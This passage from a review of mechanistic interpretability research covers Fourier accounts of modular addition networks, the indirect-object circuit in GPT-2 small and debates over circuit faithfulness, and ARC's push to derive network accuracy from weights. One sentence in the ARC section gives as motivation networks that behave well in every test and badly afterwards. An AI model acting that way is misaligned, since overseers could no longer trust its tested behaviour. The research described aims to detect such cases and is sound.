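This factor is zero when the two points are opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but the midpoint of each pair is at the centre. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite points, but some pairs come close. Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the second network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. When they reduced that network to one circle, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its accuracy for certain differences between a and b fell to zero, as the formula implies. The full network avoids this problem by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

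*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes this apparent case of degeneracy, in which two mechanisms perform the same task. The paper re-examines networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and finds that in the supposed clock network, too, the inputs to the MLP neurons form a filled disc, which two dimensions describe almost completely. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with standard attention were nearly indistinguishable by this test from those with constant attention. The paper concludes that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

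If they are right, the 2023 account changes only in its middle step, where attention mostly adds the two points together and the MLP does the non-linear computation. The two types of network are still not interchangeable. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the standard network kept its 100% accuracy with three circles left, while the other dropped to 91.4%.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both types as versions of a single, more general procedure modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each neuron responds to a set of possible answers that are close together on the circle at its frequency, and the network outputs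 the answer where these sets overlap most.

From this they predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their theorem, at modulus 113, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for an even chance that the right answer scores higher than every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. A modulus ten times larger needs six frequencies. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow logarithmically, for both kinds of attention and for networks without attention.

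### The MLP as numerical integration

Nanda and colleagues had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs. Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP on every input and checked that it doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the MLP does this in the network with constant attention.

Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Write s for half the summed angle, w(a + b)/2. Apart from a scaling factor, a neuron with phase φ outputs ReLU(cos(s + φ)), and its output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). If the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up their contributions approximates an integral:

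∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over one full turn of φ, and each neuron contributes one thin rectangle of the area under the curve. The clipped cosine is the sum of a constant, a wave that repeats once per turn, one that repeats twice, and faster ones. The output weights also repeat twice per turn, so the integral cancels everything except the wave that repeats twice. That wave has the angle 2s, which equals w(a + b). In the trained network, the phases were roughly evenly spread, and each neuron's output phase was almost exactly double its input phase. Yip and colleagues found that the results generalised to another 150 transformers.

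This explanation implies that ReLU could be replaced by any function that, applied to a cosine, produces a wave that repeats twice per turn. The square does this, since cos²u = ½ + ½ cos 2u, but the cube produces only waves that repeat once or three times per turn. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested this on a simpler network with no attention and modulus 23. They trained it with ReLU, then swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but fell to about 4%, or chance level, with the cube or no function at all. This is a good test because an account in which the MLP merely does something non-linear would not have predicted that the square works and the cube fails.

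He and colleagues also calculated that in an idealised version of their network, with the square in place of ReLU, the scores have false peaks at 2a and 2b as well as the correct peak at a + b. For 5 + 4 with modulus 23, the runners-up should therefore be 10 and 8. In suitable units, the right answer scores 10.5, these two score 4.75 and all the others score −1, so the false peaks cause no errors.

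### The dispute over other groups

A group, in mathematics, is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Adding with a modulus is one example. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where, unlike in addition, the order of the operations can change the result. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine two shuffles and proposed that they use a generalised form of the Fourier algorithm. The network assigns each shuffle a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to performing one shuffle after the other. This assignment is called a representation, and for modular addition the matrices are rotations. In the main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and deleting the rest did not change the loss.

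Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup exactly and found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of tracking whether a shuffle is odd or even. They found neurons that check where single cards go. Suppose the question is whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. It does if the first shuffle moves it to some place j and the second moves the card in place j to place 1. One neuron adds two numbers, one set by where the first shuffle sends the card in place 5 and the other by which place the second shuffle sends to place 1. The numbers cancel exactly when the two places match. ReLU blurs this signal because it also turns negative sums into zero. The researchers therefore expected the absolute value to work better, and when they replaced ReLU with it, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell.

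Two groups had studied the same kind of network, and each had supported a different algorithm with ablations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both had described single neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons combine. In their account, the network stores a small set of vectors that the matrices merely rearrange, and has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors. This explains why networks in the earlier results learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set for the first has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the second has ten vectors and needs 100 neurons.

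Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks they trained, counting a network as understood if the account was precise enough to guarantee high accuracy from the weights. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the card-checking account could not describe. The results were qualitatively the same as before, so passing these tests is only weak evidence for that account.

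A proof by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) supports part of the first account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* shows that for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single representation. The proof covers networks that use a square activation instead of ReLU and train on every pair, so it doesn't settle how the networks in the dispute combine their neurons.

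### Predicting what training will produce

Chughtai and colleagues found that a network's random starting weights affect which representations it learns and in what order, so an account of one network does not give the details of another. In their work on modular addition, He and colleagues traced how the starting weights produce this variation. Each neuron begins with a mixture of all frequencies, which grow at different rates. The frequency that starts out large, with its input and output phases nearly aligned, outgrows the rest. In principle, one can then predict a neuron's final frequency before training, at least when the starting weights are small. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes waves matter by writing the weights as waves from the outset. It instead tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

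*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) addresses the delayed jump. It describes networks that scored only 0.40% because so many of their training labels were wrong. The researchers extracted the phases of the waves in the weights and used them to build an idealised network, which scored 95.8%. Because the researchers supplied the clean waves themselves, the result shows that the phases were in place, but not that the original networks could have used them.

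According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, the best explanation of the jump so far treats memorising and generalising as competing circuits, one of which achieves the same result with smaller weights. Experiments have confirmed its predictions that a network which has generalised will go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples, and that with an intermediate number it will generalise only partly.

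### How the account does on the six kinds of prediction

Predicting the outputs barely tests the account, since anyone who knows the task can predict them. The scores of the wrong answers are more informative, and the five-frequency formula accounts for most of their variation. The account also predicts internal activity well, though 79 of the 512 neurons in the original network do not fit the single-frequency formula closely. The dispute about the clock shows that an account can fit well at the network's input and output and still be wrong about the steps between them. The account's best results are on interventions, especially the swapped functions.

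Predictions about new kinds of input are nearly impossible to test on this network. The 70% of pairs it did not see in training are the same kind of problem as the rest, and it cannot take the number 113 as input. The nearest substitute is to predict other networks, as McCracken and colleagues did for larger moduli.

Predictions about failures are also hard to test, because the trained networks make almost no errors. Researchers have had to damage a network to produce errors, and the pizza account correctly predicted which input pairs the damaged network would get wrong.

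Before 2024, checking the MLP meant running it on every pair, which saved no computation. The integral lets Yip and colleagues bound the MLP's error without doing that.

### Why this task could be solved

Stander and colleagues list the advantages they had over anyone studying a real-world model: access to every possible input, a small network, a task with one right answer, and well-developed mathematics for it. The mathematics was probably the most important. Modular addition looks the same after shifting all the numbers by a constant, and waves are the natural way to describe anything with that symmetry. A Fourier transform reduces the 113 apparently random numbers for each dimension to a few frequencies. Nobody knows of a comparable transform for a language model's knowledge of law or cooking.

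Training also made the networks easier to analyse. They do only one task, so no other computation shares their neurons, and the researchers kept training them long after weight decay had removed the memorised answers. A network stopped at pass 5,000 would have contained parts of two solutions. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work, and their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this one task.

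## Indirect object identification: a circuit tested for faithfulness and completeness

Unlike the modular addition networks, a language model uses the same parts for many tasks, so explaining one of its abilities first requires finding the parts involved. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* for a small point of grammar in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They also proposed three tests of whether they had found the right parts, and researchers still use them.

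In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to supply the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by subtracting the model's score (logit) for the repeated name from its score for the right name. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, a difference at which the right name is about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences.

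### Detect the repeated name, suppress it, copy the other

The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads supply the same signal, using the output of heads in earlier layers that attend to the preceding token. At the end of the sentence, four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) read this signal from the second "John" and pass it to three name-mover heads. The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, and the signal steers their attention away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

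The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Its eight backup name movers do little copying until researchers disable the regular name movers.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, but along one route they replaced a head's output with the output it produced on a sentence containing three different names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route carried information the model needed. They first tested routes from each head straight to the output, which led them to the name movers. Then they looked for heads that influence the name movers, and so on.

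The researchers also checked what some of the heads do. When they simulated a name mover head attending to a single name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Three tests of a circuit

To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences from the same template with three different names. The average preserves the grammar but not the information about which name occurs twice. Write M for the model, C for the circuit, F for the average logit difference, and C \ K for the circuit without a set of parts K. The tests are:

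- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every part v of C, there should be a set K of other parts for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Completeness is there to catch missing backups. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, and head B adds 3 only when A is silent. A researcher who has found only A would measure the following:

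| Disabled | Model (A and B) | Circuit (A only) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 0 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete, since the two scores differ by 3 when K is {A}. Adding B makes it complete. B also passes the minimality test because removing it when A is disabled lowers the score from 3 to 0, although removing B alone changes nothing.

The real circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56. Every head passed the minimality test, though for some the change was only about 1% of the model's logit difference. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups, such as all the name movers, the circuit stayed close to the model. They then searched for the worst subsets, adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's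 logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain most of them.

They also tested a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, whereas the full circuit's was 0.46 away, so the simpler circuit was better on faithfulness alone. But removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete. The two circuits did about equally badly under the deliberate search.

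Later papers have changed these definitions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures completeness by removing the whole circuit and checking how much of the model's performance remains. This applies the original test to only one subset, K = C, so it would detect the missing backup in the toy example but could miss the kind of mixed subsets on which the IOI circuit failed. Minimality also has several definitions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit may break when it loses any single part and still work when it loses several. For example, if one head adds 2 and a negative head subtracts 2, removing either changes the output but removing both does not.

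### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers when a model recalls facts. It calls this surprising, because the model never loses a layer in normal use and the spare capacity seems wasteful.

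In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the correct next token. If nothing compensated, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower that score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

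Perhaps 30% of the effect comes from a normalisation step just before the output, and needs no backup heads. This step divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head whose output aligns with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are larger after the division. Another part of the effect comes from a few MLP neurons, different ones for different prompts, that normally cancel some of what earlier components have written.

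An ablation therefore measures the effect of removing the head combined with the rest of the network's reaction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but birds recover their song after losing the region permanently. Seeing only one of these experiments could lead someone to the wrong conclusion about what the region does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a part is supposed to perform, then deriving which downstream quantities an intervention should and should not change.

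### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, applies this advice systematically. The researcher states a hypothesis about what information each part carries, then replaces each part's activation with one from a different input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. If performance falls, some part carries information the hypothesis leaves out.

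Wang and colleagues ran a limited check of this kind on the heads that detect the repeated name. They hold that these heads mainly pass on a position. Swapping in activations from sentences with other names in the same positions should therefore have little effect, while swapping in a different position signal should have a large one. Changing the names had less than 8% of the effect of disrupting the S-inhibition heads, and changing the position signal had at least 88%.

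The full method tests all the parts together and treats every path from input to output separately. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) consider it rigorous but often intractable, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through any of 12 heads or skip the layer, so there are 13¹² (about 23 trillion) paths through the attention heads alone.

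### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven earlier studies ablated in the same way. They then varied the ablation method on the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of connections but tested by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they took replacement activations from a single other sentence rather than an average, and when they ablated at every token position.

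The score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The real circuit's logit difference was also too low on some sentences and too high on others, so its average score hid large errors on individual sentences.

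Some of these choices change what a circuit must include to pass the test. Setting a head's output to zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must include the parts that compute it. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences leaves that information in place. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which circuit is best for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation.

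*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that faithfulness on IOI levels off at 85–90% in a standard model, and that closing the remaining gap takes a much larger circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the three tests to how models learn from examples in a prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer. With 189 heads, the circuit's margin was larger than the intact model's (0.89 compared with 0.55 on one kind of label), so it did the task well without matching the model closely.

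Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar requirements into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: circuit and model should each outscore the other about half the time.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

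Two circuits that programmers had built into a network's weights passed all three tests, but the IOI circuit failed all three. The equivalence test is very strict, because a circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail it. Failing the independence test is more damaging, because it means that information relevant to the task remains outside the circuit. The circuit failed the minimality test because about 20% of its connections could be removed without much loss. This is compatible with the 2022 result, because Wang and colleagues counted a head as necessary if it mattered after certain others were removed, whereas Shi and colleagues removed connections with the rest of the circuit in place. The circuit is still far from arbitrary, since it was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model.

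### Several circuits for one network

Another circuit might pass the same tests equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that each gave the right output on their own. Each circuit could be read as a combination of logic gates in 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then took two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

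As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so it may also be lower in language models, where many tasks share the same parts.

The 85 circuits had to pass only a test of faithfulness, and a completeness test would probably reject many of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two nodes, A and B, that both copy the input, and an output that is on if either node is on. A alone and B alone are both faithful and minimal, so requiring minimality does not settle which is right. Disabling A shows that the circuit of A alone is incomplete, because the network keeps working and the circuit stops. But interventions do not always leave a single answer, since the 159 matches had already passed a test that used them.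 Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them predict well and allow control of the network.

Later work found that different circuits can produce the same behaviour in language models too, much as very different lobster circuits can produce the same rhythm. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with few connections in common. There are so many possible sets of connections that some must add up to nearly the same output, and a small difference in output doesn't change the answer if the model scores one answer clearly above the rest. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

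Researchers disagree about whether such circuits are different mechanisms or different samples of the same one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words that appeared at different frequencies in the training data. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words also worked for common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that each search finds one of many interchangeable circuits.

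*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion for IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale searched for circuits using thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and agreement in how the circuits behaved was barely above chance. The most common result attributed IOI to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late layers.

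The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. Mahale's range from 10 connections to 10,000, and a circuit of 10 can overlap by at most 0.2% with one of 5,000. But even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in whether their main layers were early, middle or late. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the ablation and the measure of success. If the ablation partly defines the task, some of his circuits describe different tasks.

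### What the IOI circuit can predict

For sentences like those in the templates, the circuit description is enough to predict which name GPT-2 small will choose, and roughly how disabling one of the named groups of heads will change the average score. The search for the worst subsets showed that it is not enough for arbitrary combinations of heads. It also explains only the attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running in their experiments, and when they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

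The researchers used the circuit to predict how the model would behave on one new kind of input. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. They introduced John and Mary, added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and then described John giving someone a bottle of milk. The model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. Errors increased as predicted, but the three-step procedure would eliminate both names, leaving no basis for choosing between them, and the description does not explain how the model still got 77% right.

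The circuit fails on some ordinary sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for inputs on which the circuit's output differs most from the model's. Many of the worst involved a romantic object, a "kiss" or a "necklace", which suggests that heads outside the circuit become active in such contexts. The test was harsher than the original because the replacement activations came from sentences with different objects and places as well as different names. Automated searches do not necessarily find better circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) lists circuits for seven variants of IOI, with each circuit containing 5% of the model's connections. None had a faithfulness score above 0.40, even on the variant it came from.

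The circuit is worst at predicting the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the circuit's choice of name with the model's on each sentence. They agreed on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong; on the rest, the circuit gave the correct name. Overall agreement is still about 99% because the model errs on fewer than 1% of sentences. The model's mistakes tend to be close calls that a small difference could reverse, but the circuit still matched them less often than it matched equally close correct answers. These figures also depend on the ablation. When it used activations from single sentences instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its faithfulness fell from 0.956 to 0.644.

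Automated methods had the same problem, including some designed to match the model's whole output rather than the right answer. One of them, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect. Makou and colleagues report that a version of it performs best on average on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), a set of tasks for comparing such methods. On IOI, an EAP-IG circuit with a fifth of the model's connections reproduced 41.7% of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues also used six settings from the benchmark. On hard science questions, a circuit with 1% of a Gemma model's connections kept 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Errors made up 38% of the examples used to find that circuit, so the rarity of errors can't fully explain why it reproduced them less well.

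Zhang and colleagues partly recovered the missing errors by restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and token position to the 2022 circuit. On new sentences, the circuit then reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one case, a restored head changed where the S-inhibition heads and name movers attended, and the circuit gave the model's wrong answer, "Courtney", instead of "Sara".

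## Small networks whose accuracy must be derived from their weights

The circuit for indirect object identification predicted GPT-2 small's right answers much better than its mistakes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) requires an account to give the right rate of mistakes. ARC asks for a mechanistic estimate, which is a figure for a network's accuracy or loss deduced from its weights rather than measured by running it on examples. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) treats such an estimate as the explanation of why a trained network performs well. It comes with a collection of networks that have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and do simple tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

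### Deduction instead of sampling

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a June 2026 post by one of ARC's researchers, offers the working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to single neurons as well as whole networks.

The post illustrates the rule with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 600 score +1 and 400 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 200/1,000, or 0.2. A mechanistic estimate starts at zero, because we know of no reason for +1 to be more common than −1. The checked numbers add only 200 to the total, so the estimate becomes 200/2³⁰, which is still practically zero. If the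 true average were 0.2, there would have to be a reason, and a mechanistic estimate could reach 0.2 only by using that reason.

Accuracy must be derived from the weights, even though sampling estimates it reliably, because ARC wants to examine networks that might behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Good behaviour on samples is weak evidence that such a network will behave well later.

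### Two ways to grade an estimate

One of ARC's measures compares a method's squared error with that of random sampling given the same amount of compute. If a network is right with probability p, estimating p from N random inputs gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. The 432-parameter network described below is right 95.3% of the time and needs about 2,900 multiplications per run. Ten thousand runs therefore take about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second, and typically give the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points.

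ARC conjectures that deduction can always keep up with this, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. For any network, there should be an explanation, not much longer than the list of the network's weights, with which an algorithm can achieve

squared error ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. Sampling 1/ε² inputs has the same error and cost. As it stands, the statement is trivial, since the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, a "context", and asks for accurate estimates on average over random contexts. A short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

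The principle requires the algorithm only to match sampling, because some facts have no explanation. Suppose a program has 100 yes-or-no inputs, but only ten affect its output, and it happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. An explanation can rule out the other 90 inputs, but the 49% is an accident, so the algorithm has to find it by checking the combinations. If it has time to check only half of them, it will do little better than sampling. ARC expects a much larger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

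The other measure, surprise accounting, is expressed in bits. A check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit to the total, and a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ adds k bits. The total includes both the surprising checks within the explanation and any surprise that remains about the accuracy given the estimate. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no greater than the bits of optimisation used to select it. Selecting one network out of 2ᵏ takes k bits of optimisation, so training can account for k bits of coincidence.

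### Ten parameters and forty bits

The networks ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second largest. They are recurrent. After each number x, a network updates its neurons h, and at the end it scores the positions:

h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

scores = W_oh h

The test inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

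The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and ten weights. Its task is to find the second largest of its inputs, which is the smaller one because it reads only two numbers. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong, and we can derive this rate from the weights.

Scaling a neuron's activity up or down makes no difference if its outgoing weights compensate, so we can set the two input weights to +1 and −1. Call the neurons u and v and the numbers x₀ and x₁. If x₀ is positive, then after both numbers

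u = ReLU(x₁ − p x₀)

v = ReLU(r x₀ − x₁)

where p and r are the sizes of two of the weights in W_hh. In the trained network, p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. The score for the second position minus the score for the first is

D = Bv − Au

where A and B are positive and come from the output weights. The network picks x₁ as the smaller number when D is positive. There are three cases:

- If x₁ is below p x₀, only v is active. D is positive, and the answer is right.
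- If x₁ is above r x₀, only u is active. D is negative, and the answer is right.
- Between these limits both neurons are active, and D = (Ap + Br)x₀ − (A + B)x₁.

In the last case, D should change sign exactly where x₁ equals x₀, which requires Ap + Br to equal A + B. ARC found that the two coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹). A negative x₀ gives three similar cases with the other two weights in W_hh.

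All the errors therefore lie in two thin wedges. If we plot each pair as a point, the correct boundary is the diagonal x₀ = x₁, and the network's boundary tilts away from it by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. Points drawn from the bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is

(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π = 1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate and takes a handful of operations to compute, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. The derivation also shows how to fix the network. If all ten weights are set to exactly +1 or −1, keeping their signs, the two coefficients are equal and the network makes no errors.

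ARC's tally of the surprise is as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| Near-equality in the two middle regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to balance the coefficients in the middle regions. Nobody measured the amount of optimisation, so the claim that the network is fully understood rests partly on judgement. The count of 40 is also debatable, because in each outer region the ratio of the coefficients is the size of one of the weights in W_hh, so comparing the coefficients repeats an earlier check. A stricter count would give 36.

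### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking regions one by one soon becomes infeasible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The optimisation is limited to the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is 13,824 for a network with 432 parameters at 32 bits each. An explanation that used one bit per region would exceed this limit at about 14,000 regions.

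The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries in its weights, which let one calculation cover several regions. Using different symmetries gave two estimates that required different amounts of computation, and ARC roughly matched sampling. An estimate for a single network can be close by luck, so the researchers added noise to the weights many times and averaged the squared error over the altered networks. They think they more or less fully understand this network but are less sure than for the smaller one. They also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

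The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. Here the researchers looked for features. Two neurons, numbers 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the other neurons and follow approximately these rules:

n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄ ← ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Together they keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 takes over the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it:

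| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the newest number. Neuron 6 does the same with a maximum that leaves out the number just before the newest, and neuron 1 instead leaves out the one before that. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because omitting a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

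None of this is enough to derive the trained network's accuracy. The rules cover five of its 16 neurons, and most of the other eleven have denser connections. The researchers have not matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The rules are also approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complex neurons. Somebody who knew only that the network compares leave-one-out maxima would expect it to be right nearly always, rather than 95.3% of the time, because that description omits the cause of its errors.

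### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

ARC challenged its readers to estimate this network's accuracy without sampling, as closely as sampling would with the same compute. One of several readers who worked on it found that the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follows a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula's coefficients come from recorded activity, but ARC's rule requires deducing them from the weights.

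Martin Keane found that the network is right 100% of the time when all the inputs except the largest two are set to zero. The errors must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers, and an account of how the network handles only the largest two would predict perfect accuracy. Keane also pointed out that the network becomes linear once we know which neurons are active at each step, so the steps combine into a single matrix. Calculating the accuracy then requires the probability of each pattern of active neurons and the probability of a right answer given that pattern. Estimating these probabilities from sample runs would mean measuring the accuracy by sampling again instead of deriving it from the weights.

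The challenge was apparently still open as of August 2026. Paul Christiano, who had just returned to ARC as executive director, wrote in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* (2026) that "We can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. His assessment is harsher than ARC's January verdict on the two smaller networks, perhaps because those analyses were done by hand and Christiano wants methods that scale to the largest models.

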